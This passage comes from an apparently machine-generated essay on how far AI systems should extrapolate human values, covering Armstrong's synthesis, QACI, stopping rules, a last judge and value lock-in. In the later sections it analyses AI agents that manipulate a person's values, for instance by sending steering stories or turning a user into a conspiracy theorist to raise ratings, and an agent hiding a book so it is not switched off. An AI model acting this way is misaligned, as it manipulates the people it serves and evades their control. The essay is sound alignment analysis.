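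Suppose his liking for bacon has a weight of 5 and his wish to be slim has a weight of 4. His wish to avoid liposuction has a weight of 6 in futures with the "lazy" description and 0 in the others. Bacon with surgery satisfies the first two wishes and scores 9. Bacon without surgery scores 5 plus the average weight of the third wish. If half of the permitted futures have the "lazy" description, that average is 3, and the AI recommends surgery by 9 to 8. If three-quarters have it, the average is 4.5, and the AI recommends against surgery by 9.5 to 9.

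Suppose instead that he hears both descriptions in every future, but the second moves him half as much as the first because he has already started to form a view. If the first moves him by 6, the second moves him back by 3, so he ends up 3 against surgery if he hears "lazy" first and 3 in favor if he hears "efficient" first. With a limit of one description, he would end up 6 against or 6 in favor, so in this case a tighter limit makes the order matter more.

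A limit on reflection can make a person's conclusion depend on the order in which he hears arguments, even if he weighs each one fairly. When ten arguments bear on a question, the order makes no difference if he hears them all, but if he has time for only three, it determines which three he hears.

Armstrong averages over every order when meta-preferences conflict, and an AI could treat arguments the same way. Averaging the man's two results gives 0, which removes the advantage of speaking first. It also treats him as indifferent, though he would have had a definite opinion after hearing the arguments in either order. That may be the right conclusion when the AI can leave the choice to him, since nothing about him now settles the matter. But the average still depends on which arguments are on the list. If we add a second hostile description, such as "vain people can cheat by", and the third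 description he hears moves him a quarter as much as the first, the average over all six orders becomes 3.5 against surgery, even though the new description adds only another insult.

Averaging over orders therefore works well against accidents of timing, but it doesn't correct a biased or repetitive list. When different orders lead to very different results, the AI can leave the decision to him, as Nora's agent left the decision about meat to her.

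### Indirect normativity

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) specifies a much longer process. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to determine its goal instead of stating the goal outright. In Christiano's version, the AI adopts whatever utility function a simulated person eventually chooses. This person lives in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful computers and thinks about what is valuable. Christiano defines the simulated person as the simplest model that fits a record of how a real person responds to things.

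Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously be terrible. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The proposal's attraction is that people under pressure to prevent a catastrophe can leave the philosophy to someone who has as much time as they need.

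The setting limits influence by keeping the outside world away from the simulated person, but it doesn't limit the time, steps or distance of their reflection. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano likewise defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after idealized reflection, without saying how much reflection.

Even the limit on influence may fail. One critic worried that the AI could influence the hypothetical person to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. One reply is that the AI has no such influence if the simulation doesn't take it into account. But a person with powerful computers who had to write a goal for a superintelligent AI would have good reason to study how such an AI would behave, perhaps by simulating one. That would give the AI a way to influence the choice from inside the simulation.

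### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) start with a limit that looks much firmer. A user, Cindy, fills a large file with random data, called the question, and stores an answer on her computer some time later, perhaps after a day. The random data lets an AI locate the question in the history of the world. The AI's goal then refers to what Cindy would have answered if the file had held a different text. Leake and Persson set this out mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. The inserted text is a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions, and the AI looks for an action that scores well according to the answer. In an earlier version, the request was for a utility function.

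Cindy has one day and a file of limited size, a gigabyte in the original description. But her answer can be a formula that contains another question for another counterfactual Cindy, along with her notes. That Cindy can do the same, and so on for as long as they like, so the whole process is unbounded even though each interval is limited. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* includes a heading for posts on QACI as an implementation of long reflection or CEV, which fits this reading.

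QACI still differs from one long reflection because every Cindy starts the day with the values the real Cindy had when she made the file, and only text passes from one to the next. No Cindy lives through centuries of gradual change, and any Cindy who finds the notes appalling can say so. But this gives present preferences only limited protection, because each Cindy has one day to judge conclusions that may rest on a million days of work, and she will have to take most of them on trust.

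Accidents also become more likely as a chain gets longer. A Cindy might die on a walk, or spill coffee on the keyboard and send nonsense to the next interval. If one interval in 100,000 went wrong unnoticed, a chain of a million would contain about ten such failures. Leake has suggested putting slightly different versions of each question to a thousand Cindys and filtering out garbled answers. This should work against accidents like spilled coffee, which are unlikely to affect most of the Cindys at once. It wouldn't work against an idea that nearly every Cindy found irresistible. Leake has no answer to that danger, but thinks it unlikely enough for the plan to be promising.

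### Reflection environments and strategies

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor distinguishes a person's reflection environment (the options they have while reflecting) from their reflection strategy (how they use those options). In his favorite environment, the person stays in a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser that tries to be neutral about values. They can talk to simulated historical figures, have a copy of themselves experience new kinds of emotion, or find out what they would value if they had read the same philosophers in a different order. In the end, they or a copy they trust must give the adviser a precise statement of values.

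The experiment with reading order has an advantage over averaging because the person sees how the results differ and can decide what to make of the differences. But they still make that decision after reading the philosophers in one particular order, which may influence what they decide.

Gloor distinguishes open-minded strategies, which postpone forming convictions to learn as much as possible, from conservative ones, which protect some convictions from the start. A conservative strategy works like a distance limit that people set for themselves. For example, someone might refuse to reconsider whether to help others but stay open about how to compare populations of different sizes.

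Gloor argues that neither strategy is best for everybody, partly because nobody can set up an open-minded reflection without making judgments first. Living alone for years might make a person lonely, and adding friends would pull them toward their friends' values. Because the outside world is on pause, no cause would feel urgent, so a person might never form the commitments that come from facing an emergency. If people are fit to make these judgments before they reflect, they may also be fit to form some moral convictions then.

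A commenter asked how that could be safe for someone who is still confused about consciousness, and what would stop a persuasive argument from overturning the conviction later. Gloor answered that having a conviction means little more than being very confident that one won't change one's mind, and that people can stay open to changing it through a process they endorse. So even the conservative limit leaves room for later changes of mind, and whoever applies it has to judge whether a process deserves endorsement.

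The person also decides when to finish, and Gloor defines these procedures as what people would do with unlimited time and resources. This allows disasters that a time limit would prevent. In one of his examples, a person asks for a simulation to learn about kinds of pleasure, stays for centuries and forgets their ideals. Another example is a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it. A time limit would not help in that case, because one bite might be enough.

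He also describes an environment in which reflection is sure to end. A superintelligent adviser writes a fixed tree of yes-or-no questions, and each set of answers leads to a type of values, as in a personality quiz. Twenty questions would allow about a million results, and the adviser could ensure that none was fanatical. Gloor expects that many people, himself included, wouldn't want this because they would have too little control over the outcome and too little understanding of it.

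| Process | Who reflects | With what help | When it ends | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's permitted futures | The person, in predicted futures | Ordinary life, without undue influence from the AI | No fixed end, but later days count for less | A weight for each value |
| Christiano's indirect normativity | A simulated person | Powerful computers | When the simulated person decides | A utility function |
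| QACI | Counterfactual versions of the user | Notes from earlier intervals | When a version of the user asks no further question | A scoring of the AI's actions |
| Gloor's favorite environment | The person and their copies | A superintelligent adviser and simulations | When the person decides | A precise statement of values |
| Gloor's question tree | The person | Questions written in advance | After the last question | A type of values |

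Only the question tree is strictly bounded. Armstrong's method comes close, because it gives distant days almost no weight. The other three let the person extend the process, which makes them less useful to anyone who worries that reflection could corrupt people. Nora might already have changed for the worse when she decides whether to continue. She could set the limit before she starts, but she wouldn't know what she might learn by going slightly further.

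### Fifteen minutes of reflection with 500 people

All of these processes are hypothetical. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a short form of reflection with 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three messages that a chatbot might receive, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, or somebody asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

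GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to when answering. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made in their own lives. The interview was meant to produce a short card describing one value, which the participant could edit, and 97% of participants ended up with a card.

GPT-4 also wrote stories in which an imaginary person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and judged whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues consider a new value wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that situation, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding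 than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. When a majority approved of a move, it became an arrow in the paper's "moral graph".

The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented. Participants saw one value that others had judged wiser than their own and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% then thought their own value had a fair place in the graph.

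These results are encouraging for small steps, because nobody had to imagine an idealized self and most people accepted a ranking that put someone else's value above theirs. However, the graph combines their judgments into longer chains than any participant considered. To find the best value for a situation, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that passes support along the arrows. If some people judge B wiser than A and others judge C wiser than B, the first group's approval also raises C's rank, though they may never have considered C. Klingefjord and colleagues think this is justified for at least one step and want more research on longer chains. They also hope that a superintelligent AI could add new values and arrows for people to check. People could then end up very far from the values they started with, through a long series of steps that were each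 small enough to approve.

A more immediate worry is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. The near absence of cycles is only mildly reassuring, because the same model proposed all the moves. A better test would be to give other participants an equally good story about the reverse move. If they approved of that too, the arrow would reflect how the stories were written more than anyone's values.

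Newer experiments give some idea of how much a short conversation can change people's moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. The participants then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral discussion.

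When the first chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings of the cases discussed with the other chatbot hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that the influence went unnoticed.

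The experiment is small and can't fully separate the effect of steering from the effect of reflection. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed people toward the middle. Thinking harder about a case might also make extreme judgments more moderate, and the comparison chatbot didn't control for this because it didn't discuss moral questions. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have separated the two explanations. Under either explanation, a few minutes of conversation changed people's moral judgments for at least two weeks, so a short time limit doesn't guarantee a small change.

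Some effects fade faster. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that discussing a dilemma with a language model temporarily shifted people's value priorities toward a personal focus. Participants read three dilemmas. They wrote advice about the first and third without AI, and some discussed the second with a language model. The study measured their value priorities after each dilemma. If Nora's agent measured her values just as such a conversation ended, it would record the shift as the result of her reflection. The agent could ask her again the next day, which should catch a change that wears off in hours but not one that lasts as long as those Teng and colleagues found.

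## Deciding when to stop reflecting

If Nora's agent questions her again the day after a conversation, it can also use her answer to decide whether she has thought enough. It might end the reflection if her answer has stopped changing and continue if it hasn't. This would be a stopping rule, a test that someone applies during reflection to decide when to end it. Unlike a budget of a month, which ends Nora's thinking after a month whatever has happened, a stopping rule can end a pointless reflection after an hour and let a useful one continue. However, somebody has to apply the test, and if Nora does it herself, her judgment may have changed along with her values.

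### Waiting for things to settle

The simplest rule is to stop when a round of reflection changes values by less than some threshold, which requires only a way to measure change. But corrupted values can be as stable as good ones, and even uncorrupted reflection can pause for bad reasons, such as tiredness or a lack of new books. A commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* notes that the search for consistent values also ends if a person loses the urge to be consistent. Being content with the result is also weak evidence that it is time to stop, since people who don't regret a plan may have overlooked another that they would find much better, as Rawls (1999) observes in *A Theory of Justice*.

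Small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose the weight of one of Nora's values rises by 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent would stop after 100 rounds, when the weight had risen by about 5.2. If the agent had continued, the rise would have doubled by about round 18,000 and kept growing without limit.

Another rule is to stop when further reflection would no longer change the decision. This demands much less, because Nora's values can remain unsettled as long as every plausible result leads to the same purchase. She needs only one fact to switch egg brands, and more moral reflection probably wouldn't switch her back. But the agent has to predict what she would conclude from arguments she hasn't heard, and a choice that stays the same through three rounds of reflection may change in the fourth. The rule can also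 keep her thinking too long about two almost equally good dinners, since each new consideration may reverse her choice even though it hardly matters which one she picks.

This rule works best for small, separate decisions. If an AI is choosing one utility function to govern everything it does afterward, almost any change in values would affect the choice, so the AI would have to wait for nearly all of those values to settle.

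### Weighing the gain against the cost

Rawls treats deliberation as an activity like any other, which people should continue until improving their plan further is no longer likely to be worth the time and effort. He thinks a satisfactory plan is often good enough, and he sees nothing irrational even in disliking deliberation, provided the person accepts the consequences. This dislike becomes irrational when it leads to mishaps that the person would admit, on reflection, they should have thought ahead to avoid.

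The statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of thinking. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied a similar idea to machines. They treated each computation as an action and valued it by its expected improvement to what the machine does next, minus the loss from the delay. A computation that can't change what the machine does has no value. Suppose Nora's agent rates a curry at 7 and lentils at 5, and checking a review has a 20% chance of showing that the curry deserves only a 2. The agent would then switch to lentils and gain 3, so the expected gain from checking is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. It should read the review if the delay would lower utility by 0.5 and skip it if the delay would lower utility by 1.

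Rawls defines a person's real good by the plan they would choose with full information, and his rule only determines how hard to look for that plan. It doesn't make present preferences the target. An hour of simulated thought may take a fast AI almost no time or effort, so under the rule it could continue nearly to the endpoint. Anyone who wants an AI to stop much earlier must also consider the risk that reflection will destroy something valuable.

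Suppose the first round of reflection gains 10 and each later round gains half as much as the one before. Each round takes time worth 0.5 and carries a 1% risk of losing 100, perhaps because Nora stops caring about something important. The expected loss from a round is therefore 0.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.5. If the risk is only 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.6.

| Rounds | Gain from the last round | Total gain | Net gain at 1% risk | Net gain at 0.1% risk |
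|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 12 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 13 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 18.75 | 12.75 | 16.35 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 19.38 | 11.88 | 16.38 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 19.69 | 10.69 | 16.09 |

The agent should stop after three rounds at the higher risk and after five at the lower one. At the higher risk, 14 rounds would leave Nora worse off than if she had never reflected, because the total gain can't exceed 20 and the expected loss would be 21. If thinking itself involved no loss but the 1% risk remained, the expected loss per round would be 1 and the agent should stop after four.

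The agent can find these answers by looking only one round ahead. The gains keep falling while the cost stays the same, so once a round isn't worth its cost, no later round will be either. This shortcut fails when a round that gains little leads to a valuable one. Suppose the first three rounds gain 10, 1 and 8, because Nora has to learn some insect anatomy before she can think usefully about crickets. At a cost of 1.5 per round, an agent looking one round ahead would stop after the first, with a net gain of 8.5. Completing all three would bring the net gain to 14.5.

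A decision to stop can also be provisional. The commenter who proposed a cost-benefit rule in the discussion of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* imagines a universe with 10²⁰ years of computation left. The commenter argues that people near the end should use what remains to live by their morality instead of improving it, but should start reflecting again if they discovered that the universe would last another 10⁵⁰ years. A reply warns that inconsistent values are unstable in anything that improves itself. An AI that stops reflecting on such values may therefore have to protect them from its own later improvements, which again risks value lock-in.

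### Deciding how long to think about thinking

To use the cost-benefit rule, Nora's agent has to estimate the gains and risks, and those estimates also take thought. It could ask how long to spend on them, then how long to spend on that question, and so on. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) begins with the statistician Leonard Savage's version of the problem. To follow expected utility theory fully, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit, even if doing so cost more than they could win. Savage asked whether a theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

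Lipman considers a person who can take either $100 or a payment that is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The person could test the number, but might not know whether their calculator can do this, or whether buying a book of algorithms would help.

To model this person, Lipman starts with the two payments, adds every way of thinking about them, then every way of thinking about those options, and so on. He proves that if there is some limit on how much a single calculation can reveal, this sequence eventually reaches a set to which another step adds nothing. Reaching that set may take more steps than there are whole numbers, but only the economist building the model has to consider the sequence. The person picks whatever looks best in the final set.

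The proof shows that we can consistently describe people as thinking for as long as seems best to them. But Lipman allows that their perceptions may be completely inaccurate, so a designer can't use the proof to decide when an AI should stop reflecting. Mongin and Walliser (1988), in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*, had approached the regress differently and, according to Lipman, reached different conclusions. Among philosophers, Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asks whether there is a regress problem, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, asks what would make it rational to stop at some finite point, as people do every day.

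In practice, thinking about how long to reflect often soon stops being worthwhile. Suppose the agent in the earlier illustration doesn't know whether the risk is 1% or 0.1% and considers them equally likely. Its best plan is four rounds, with an expected net gain of 14.55. If it could first learn the risk, it would choose three or five rounds accordingly, and its expected net gain would be 14.69. Learning the risk is therefore worth only about 0.14, which is less than the value of the time one round takes, so the agent should go ahead with four rounds.

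If the larger possible risk is instead 20%, a round would have an expected loss of 10.55, so an agent that didn't know the risk shouldn't begin at all. Finding out the risk first would be worth about 8.2, since half the time it would reveal that five rounds were safe enough. The regress is therefore a minor problem when the possible errors are small, but becomes serious when reflection might be very dangerous. Designers can end it by giving the AI a fixed rule for how much to investigate the danger, but the AI's caution then depends on how well they chose that rule.

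### Whose values measure the gain

Russell and Wefald's method compares actions by a single utility function, and computation only improves the machine's estimates. Reflection about values can change the utility function itself. Suppose a round of thought ends Nora's concern for animals. This is the loss of 100 in the illustration if judged by her original values, but by her new values she has lost nothing and shopping has become simpler. An agent that measured gains by her later values would therefore ignore the 1% risk, subtract only 0.5 for each round, and continue for five rounds instead of three.

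If the agent measures gains by Nora's starting values, it avoids the self-referential test of judging reflection by the values that reflection has changed. After each round, it uses the weights she had at the beginning to compare what it would do for her now with what it would have done before the round.

The drawback is that a change in her values alone can never count as a gain. If four meat dinners a week is the best plan by her starting weights, every other plan scores lower by those weights, however wise the reflection that led to it. Reflection can still be worthwhile if it corrects errors in her facts or reasoning, or helps her form an opinion where she had none, such as about crickets.

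Reflection can also be worthwhile if Nora already wants to change. Rawls holds that we choose our future desires in the light of our existing ones, which include the desire to act on rational principles. Nora's mild wish for consistency is one such desire, so the agent can count some movement toward consistency as a gain. But judging change by present desires protects a man's prejudice as well as Nora's concern for animals. If he has one moral code for his own race and another for everyone else, he would count a single code as a loss unless he already wanted to be fair.

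Philosophers have a similar disagreement about reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Catherine Elgin's view that reasonable starting commitments deserve a presumption in their favor, and a more radical version of reflective equilibrium in which somebody may reject their initial beliefs after being converted by Marx or Nietzsche. An agent could take a middle position by giving Nora's starting and later values equal weight. If an outcome were a loss of 100 by her starting values and no loss by her later ones, the agent would count it as a loss of 50. A round at 1% risk would then count as a loss of 1, and the agent would stop after four rounds. The example doesn't show that equal weights are right.

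Rawls suggests a stricter way to include both. He thinks a person should be able to affirm their plan of life at every stage, so that they have no complaint at one time about what they did at another. By this standard, the agent should reject a course of reflection that ends Nora's concern for animals, since present-day Nora would object even though her later self would not. It could accept one that makes her a vegetarian if both selves approve. However, Rawls is writing about an actual life, in which the later self will exist and have to live with the earlier self's choices. If the agent only simulates Nora's reflection, nobody becomes the later Nora, and it is much less clear why her complaints should count.

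### Warning signs

In the illustration, the risk of losing something important makes up two-thirds of the downside of a round. An agent simulating Nora's reflection could reduce this risk by discarding any round that shows signs of trouble, such as the sudden disappearance of a strong value, a conclusion that depends on the order of the arguments, or an enthusiasm that overrides every objection. If this test caught nine out of ten bad rounds, the risk would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent could safely extend the reflection from three rounds to five. Yudkowsky proposed a rule of this type, under which an AI calls a programmer when its extrapolation becomes too chaotic.

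To use such a test, designers have to know what bad reflection looks like. A reply in the discussion of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* notes that people are very vulnerable to certain kinds of seduction and that AIs may be vulnerable to others, so a list based on human failures could miss the AI's. The test might also fail to detect a value that fades slowly. A sincere moral conversion might set off several alarms, since a slaveholder who comes to see that slavery is wrong, for example, suddenly gives up a strongly held belief.

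False alarms would be common even with a fairly good test. Suppose 1% of rounds are bad, and the test catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. Only about 15% of its alarms would be real, and ten good rounds would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. This is tolerable if the agent responds by asking Nora or repeating the round, but a rule that ended the reflection at the first alarm would often end it when nothing was wrong.

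### The last judge

An outside judge could catch problems that nobody had thought to list. The Last Judge that Yudkowsky considered for CEV would be somebody tolerant and broad-minded who could only say yes or no. Yudkowsky wants the programmers to be able to turn the process off but not steer it, because if they could ask for particular changes, the outcome would reflect their wishes instead of humanity's. The check matters a great deal because he accepts that CEV could in theory do terrible things, such as letting a selfish 80% of humanity disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to rule this out in advance with a bill of rights, partly because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

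The judge has to distinguish a mistake from moral progress, though even the best future would contain something that horrifies people today. Yudkowsky imagines a judge who sees weeping parents whose infants have developed into something other than human adults, along with sophisticated philosophical arguments for allowing it. The judge must decide whether this is a reason to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such a future, but admits that if he made ten such predictions, at least one would be wrong.

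If the judge says no, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts in total, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Trying sixteen versions to find one they liked would be a kind of gerrymandering, and would show that they needed to rethink their whole approach. The limit also makes the judge less likely to approve a bad version by mistake. If every version is bad and the judge wrongly approves a bad one 10% of the time, the chance that one gets through is 27% with three attempts and 81% with sixteen.

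Yudkowsky also writes that the programmers can say no at any point before the AI is irrevocably in motion, and humanity will be no worse off. That is true only if waiting is safe, and elsewhere in the document he warns that careless developers may build a fatal AI first. He suggests that continuing despite complaints of gerrymandering might be better than letting humanity perish. A judge who believed that would feel great pressure to approve a doubtful result.

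In his agenda, Armstrong also calls a last judge a sensible precaution, especially if the harm from errors outweighs the benefit of getting everything exactly right. He thinks some concerns about the synthesis as a whole, such as the fear of a future that looks wonderful but is secretly terrible, don't translate well into preferences within it. Designers could turn a few of these concerns into explicit criteria and check the finished utility function against them, or have an AI check during the synthesis. He advises them to be selective, because ordinary preferences belong in the synthesis itself.

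The judge has an easier job here than in CEV. People should recognize most of a synthesis of their own present preferences, so a horrifying result is good evidence that something went wrong. Nora could review her agent's plan for the coming year, which has a new brand of eggs, three or four meat dinners a week and no crickets. If the plan appalled her, the agent should look for its mistake. The agent could instead show her what she would want after a century of reflection. If that version of her refused to eat bread because farmers kill insects to grow wheat, Nora's horror could mean that the reflection had gone wrong or that she had not yet heard the arguments.

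## Whether present values should be fixed

The strongest objection to serving present preferences concerns an AI so powerful that nobody can redirect it later, because it could keep acting on its owner's moral mistakes after people recognize them. If a slaveholder in 1800 had owned such an AI and it had served his preferences, it might still be running his plantation with enslaved workers today. Nora could also be making a moral mistake that her grandchildren will find appalling, even if she approves her agent's plan for the coming year. A shopping agent would do little lasting harm, because she can change her mind and it will buy something else.

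Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI able to do every task as well and as cheaply as a person could preserve and competently pursue a detailed set of values for millions of years. Digital error correction would keep the record of those values accurate. For each hard decision, an institution run by AI could start a fresh copy of an AI with the original values, so that years of experience couldn't alter its judgment. In the extreme case, the institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would mean halting progress in philosophy. Forethought argues only that this is feasible, and acknowledges that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. Some stability may be necessary to preserve good things, such as liberal democracy.

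### Cruelty and regret

The objection combines several complaints, and a reply to one may not answer the others. One is that a cruel person's synthesis would be cruel, which Armstrong accepts. His method removes preferences that depend on factual errors, but he writes that if the person is evil, the result "will reflect that evilness".

He suggests dealing with cruelty when combining many people's utility functions, a step his agenda leaves for later. Designers could first remove anti-altruistic preferences, such as a wish for other people to suffer, or add rules such as human rights. Removing such preferences would work against a sadist but do less about the slaveholder, who may wish nobody harm and simply want cheap labor. Extrapolating the slaveholder's values isn't a sure remedy either, because bad aims can survive full information. This complaint therefore counts against many endpoint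 targets too.

People may also come to reject the values an AI has fixed. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers him a binding choice to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He likes the idea now but expects that by then he will want the money to go to his children. He can secure what he wants now only by overruling his later self, who will live on the pension. That may be acceptable for a tenth of a pension, but an AI that fixed all of Fernando's values would overrule his later self on every matter where his values would otherwise have changed.

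### Moral truth and unfinished philosophy

Wei Dai's worry about people with terrible meta-preferences was part of a broader argument. Armstrong's scheme seems to assume that there is no moral truth for people to discover, and Dai didn't want to commit to that or any other theory of what morality is. Dai argued that if moral realism is true and the right thing to do is maximize total pleasure, then a synthesis that devoted only a small fraction of the universe's resources to that goal would be a terrible outcome. The synthesis could still be adequate in Armstrong's sense, because each of the person's strong values would get some share.

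Dai also objected that Armstrong's scheme would fix people's values before philosophers have an agreed account of how to do philosophy well. He had a small hope that such an account would appear in time and that most philosophically sophisticated people would find it clearly right, much as the methods of mathematics and science were once confusing and are now widely accepted. Otherwise, he thought the world would need global coordination to keep competition between AI developers from locking in values. He added that nobody would need a scheme like Armstrong's if there were no race to build AI.

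Armstrong replied that moral realism seemed less coherent to him the more he worked on it, and that he would defer to a particular moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it. Designers could build strong evidence for a theory into the synthesis, or tell people about it and let their preferences change. He was willing to add some realist assumptions anyway, since he expected them to make only a small difference among adequate outcomes. In the agenda, he argues that treating the search for the right values as a process of discovery would be highly dangerous when nobody can say how to discover them.

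These replies work only if the evidence arrives before the AI is in place, because telling people about a moral discovery achieves little if the AI still works from an old synthesis. But Dai's position has a similar problem. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that people must at some point hand control to a framework they have specified in advance, and they may not know by then whether they have found the right way to do philosophy. Dai gives a good reason to wait if possible, but much less guidance to someone who has to build an AI now.

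If moral realism is true, the freedom to keep doing philosophy may matter more than the values people start with. *AGI and Lock-in* considers it possible that institutions with very different values would end up behaving similarly if they all pursued philosophy ambitiously. An institution that had banned philosophy to protect its original values would lose the chance to converge with the others.

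### Armstrong on moral growth

Many people want their own values to improve. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, takes everything seriously. He doesn't want to give that up, but he would like to care slightly more about frivolity, and he expects this to happen if he spends time with his friend Gail. A synthesis of his present preferences can help him, because his wish to change is a present meta-preference and specifies the direction of the change.

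It is harder to help somebody who wants to keep growing without knowing in what direction. Armstrong's agenda offers several substitutes for this kind of growth. People can keep gaining skills and knowledge, and learning facts can look much like moral growth. For example, someone who supports whatever political system makes humanity flourish would become an anarchist after learning that anarchism does. Society could also improve without anybody changing their mind. If an AI gave everyone's preferences roughly equal weight, it might end a practice that a powerful tenth of the population enjoys and the rest hate, but it would do nothing about a cruelty that nearly everybody approves of.

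Armstrong finds real changes in values harder to include. He considers a setting that would gradually make people less selfish, but this feels like cheating to him, because they would already know what they were going to become. He might instead let values change within limits. An AI that serves Nora's present values must treat such changes as a drawback, since her later self will want things she now values less. Her wish to keep learning has to outweigh that drawback, and someone who is confident in a moral error may have no such wish.

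He also worries that people could vanish while an AI satisfies their preferences. Nick Bostrom describes a scenario in which people hand over more and more of their thinking to software until nothing of them remains.

### Whether values will settle anyway

Armstrong answers the charge of lock-in mainly by predicting that human values will soon become stable whatever AI designers do, as people gain the ability to modify themselves. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* points out that a religious zealot could then choose to be unshakably certain of their faith. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that values might also stabilize by default if technology stopped advancing and people stopped dying, because new inventions and new generations would no longer disturb them.

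If values are about to become permanent, it matters a great deal which ones people have at the time, but that doesn't show that designers should fix them now. Suppose values will become permanent in 30 years. Fixing them today would give up 30 years of argument, and any error that people would have corrected in that time would last indefinitely. The prediction could also be wrong, and a powerful AI built on it could make values permanent that would otherwise have kept changing.

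Armstrong could reply that values might get worse over those 30 years, through drift or manipulation. This is a serious objection, but it depends on whether open debate corrupts people's values more often than it improves them. The end of legal slavery suggests that debate sometimes improves them a great deal, though people who judge the change by today's values are bound to approve of it.

### Redoing the synthesis every year

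Designers could try to avoid lock-in by redoing the synthesis at intervals. Nora's agent could measure her preferences every January and act on the new ones for the rest of the year. Armstrong's agenda allows for an AI that keeps learning while the person's views change, if designers have a good definition of when the AI is influencing what it learns. Such updates would let Nora correct some of her mistakes and would largely address Fernando's complaint.

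The main difficulty is that the agent can influence a person's values. In a two-year example, the agent can spend the first year either leaving Nora alone, so that she stays concerned about animals, or sending her a steady stream of cheerful stories about farming, which leave her untroubled. In the second year, it chooses between a careful menu and cheap chicken every night.

| Second-year menu | Concerned Nora's rating | Untroubled Nora's rating |
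|---|---|---|
| Careful menu | 7 | 5 |
| Chicken every night | 2 | 10 |

An agent that aims to please the Nora of the second year will send the stories, because it can then get a rating of 10 instead of 7. An agent that serves the Nora of the first year has no reason to send them, since she rates the chicken at 2. But if she becomes untroubled on her own, this agent will keep serving the careful menu, which she now rates at 5, and refuse her requests for chicken. It behaves worse if she starts out untroubled and begins to care about animals after reading a book about farms, because it will keep serving chicken that she now rates at 2. If it knew that the book might lead her to switch it off, it would also have a reason to hide the book.

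Measuring Nora's preferences every January doesn't remove these motives. If the agent cares how satisfied she will be in later years, it can use this year to make her easier to please. If it cares only about last January's values, it has a reason to make the next measurement come out the same. Armstrong's counterfactual methods could remove both motives by having the agent serve what Nora would have wanted next January if it had never tried to influence her. But the agent would then have to ignore anything she really learned from it.

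Small changes could also add up. If each yearly synthesis lowered the weight of Nora's concern for animals by 10%, a change she might not notice, only about 35% of that weight would remain after ten years. She would have gone through a version of the long reflection that Armstrong wants to avoid, using each year's values to approve the next year's. A new synthesis also can't undo everything an earlier one led to, such as the extinction of a species.

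### Eight ways to serve a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in general. In their model, a person's state of mind determines how they rate the AI's actions, and those actions can change that state of mind. One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure at 100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them loses 100 once and then gains 100 each time, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

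A more general proof covers simple cases in which an AI can make one irreversible change to a person. If the changed person's long-run average rating would be higher than the unchanged person's could ever be, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

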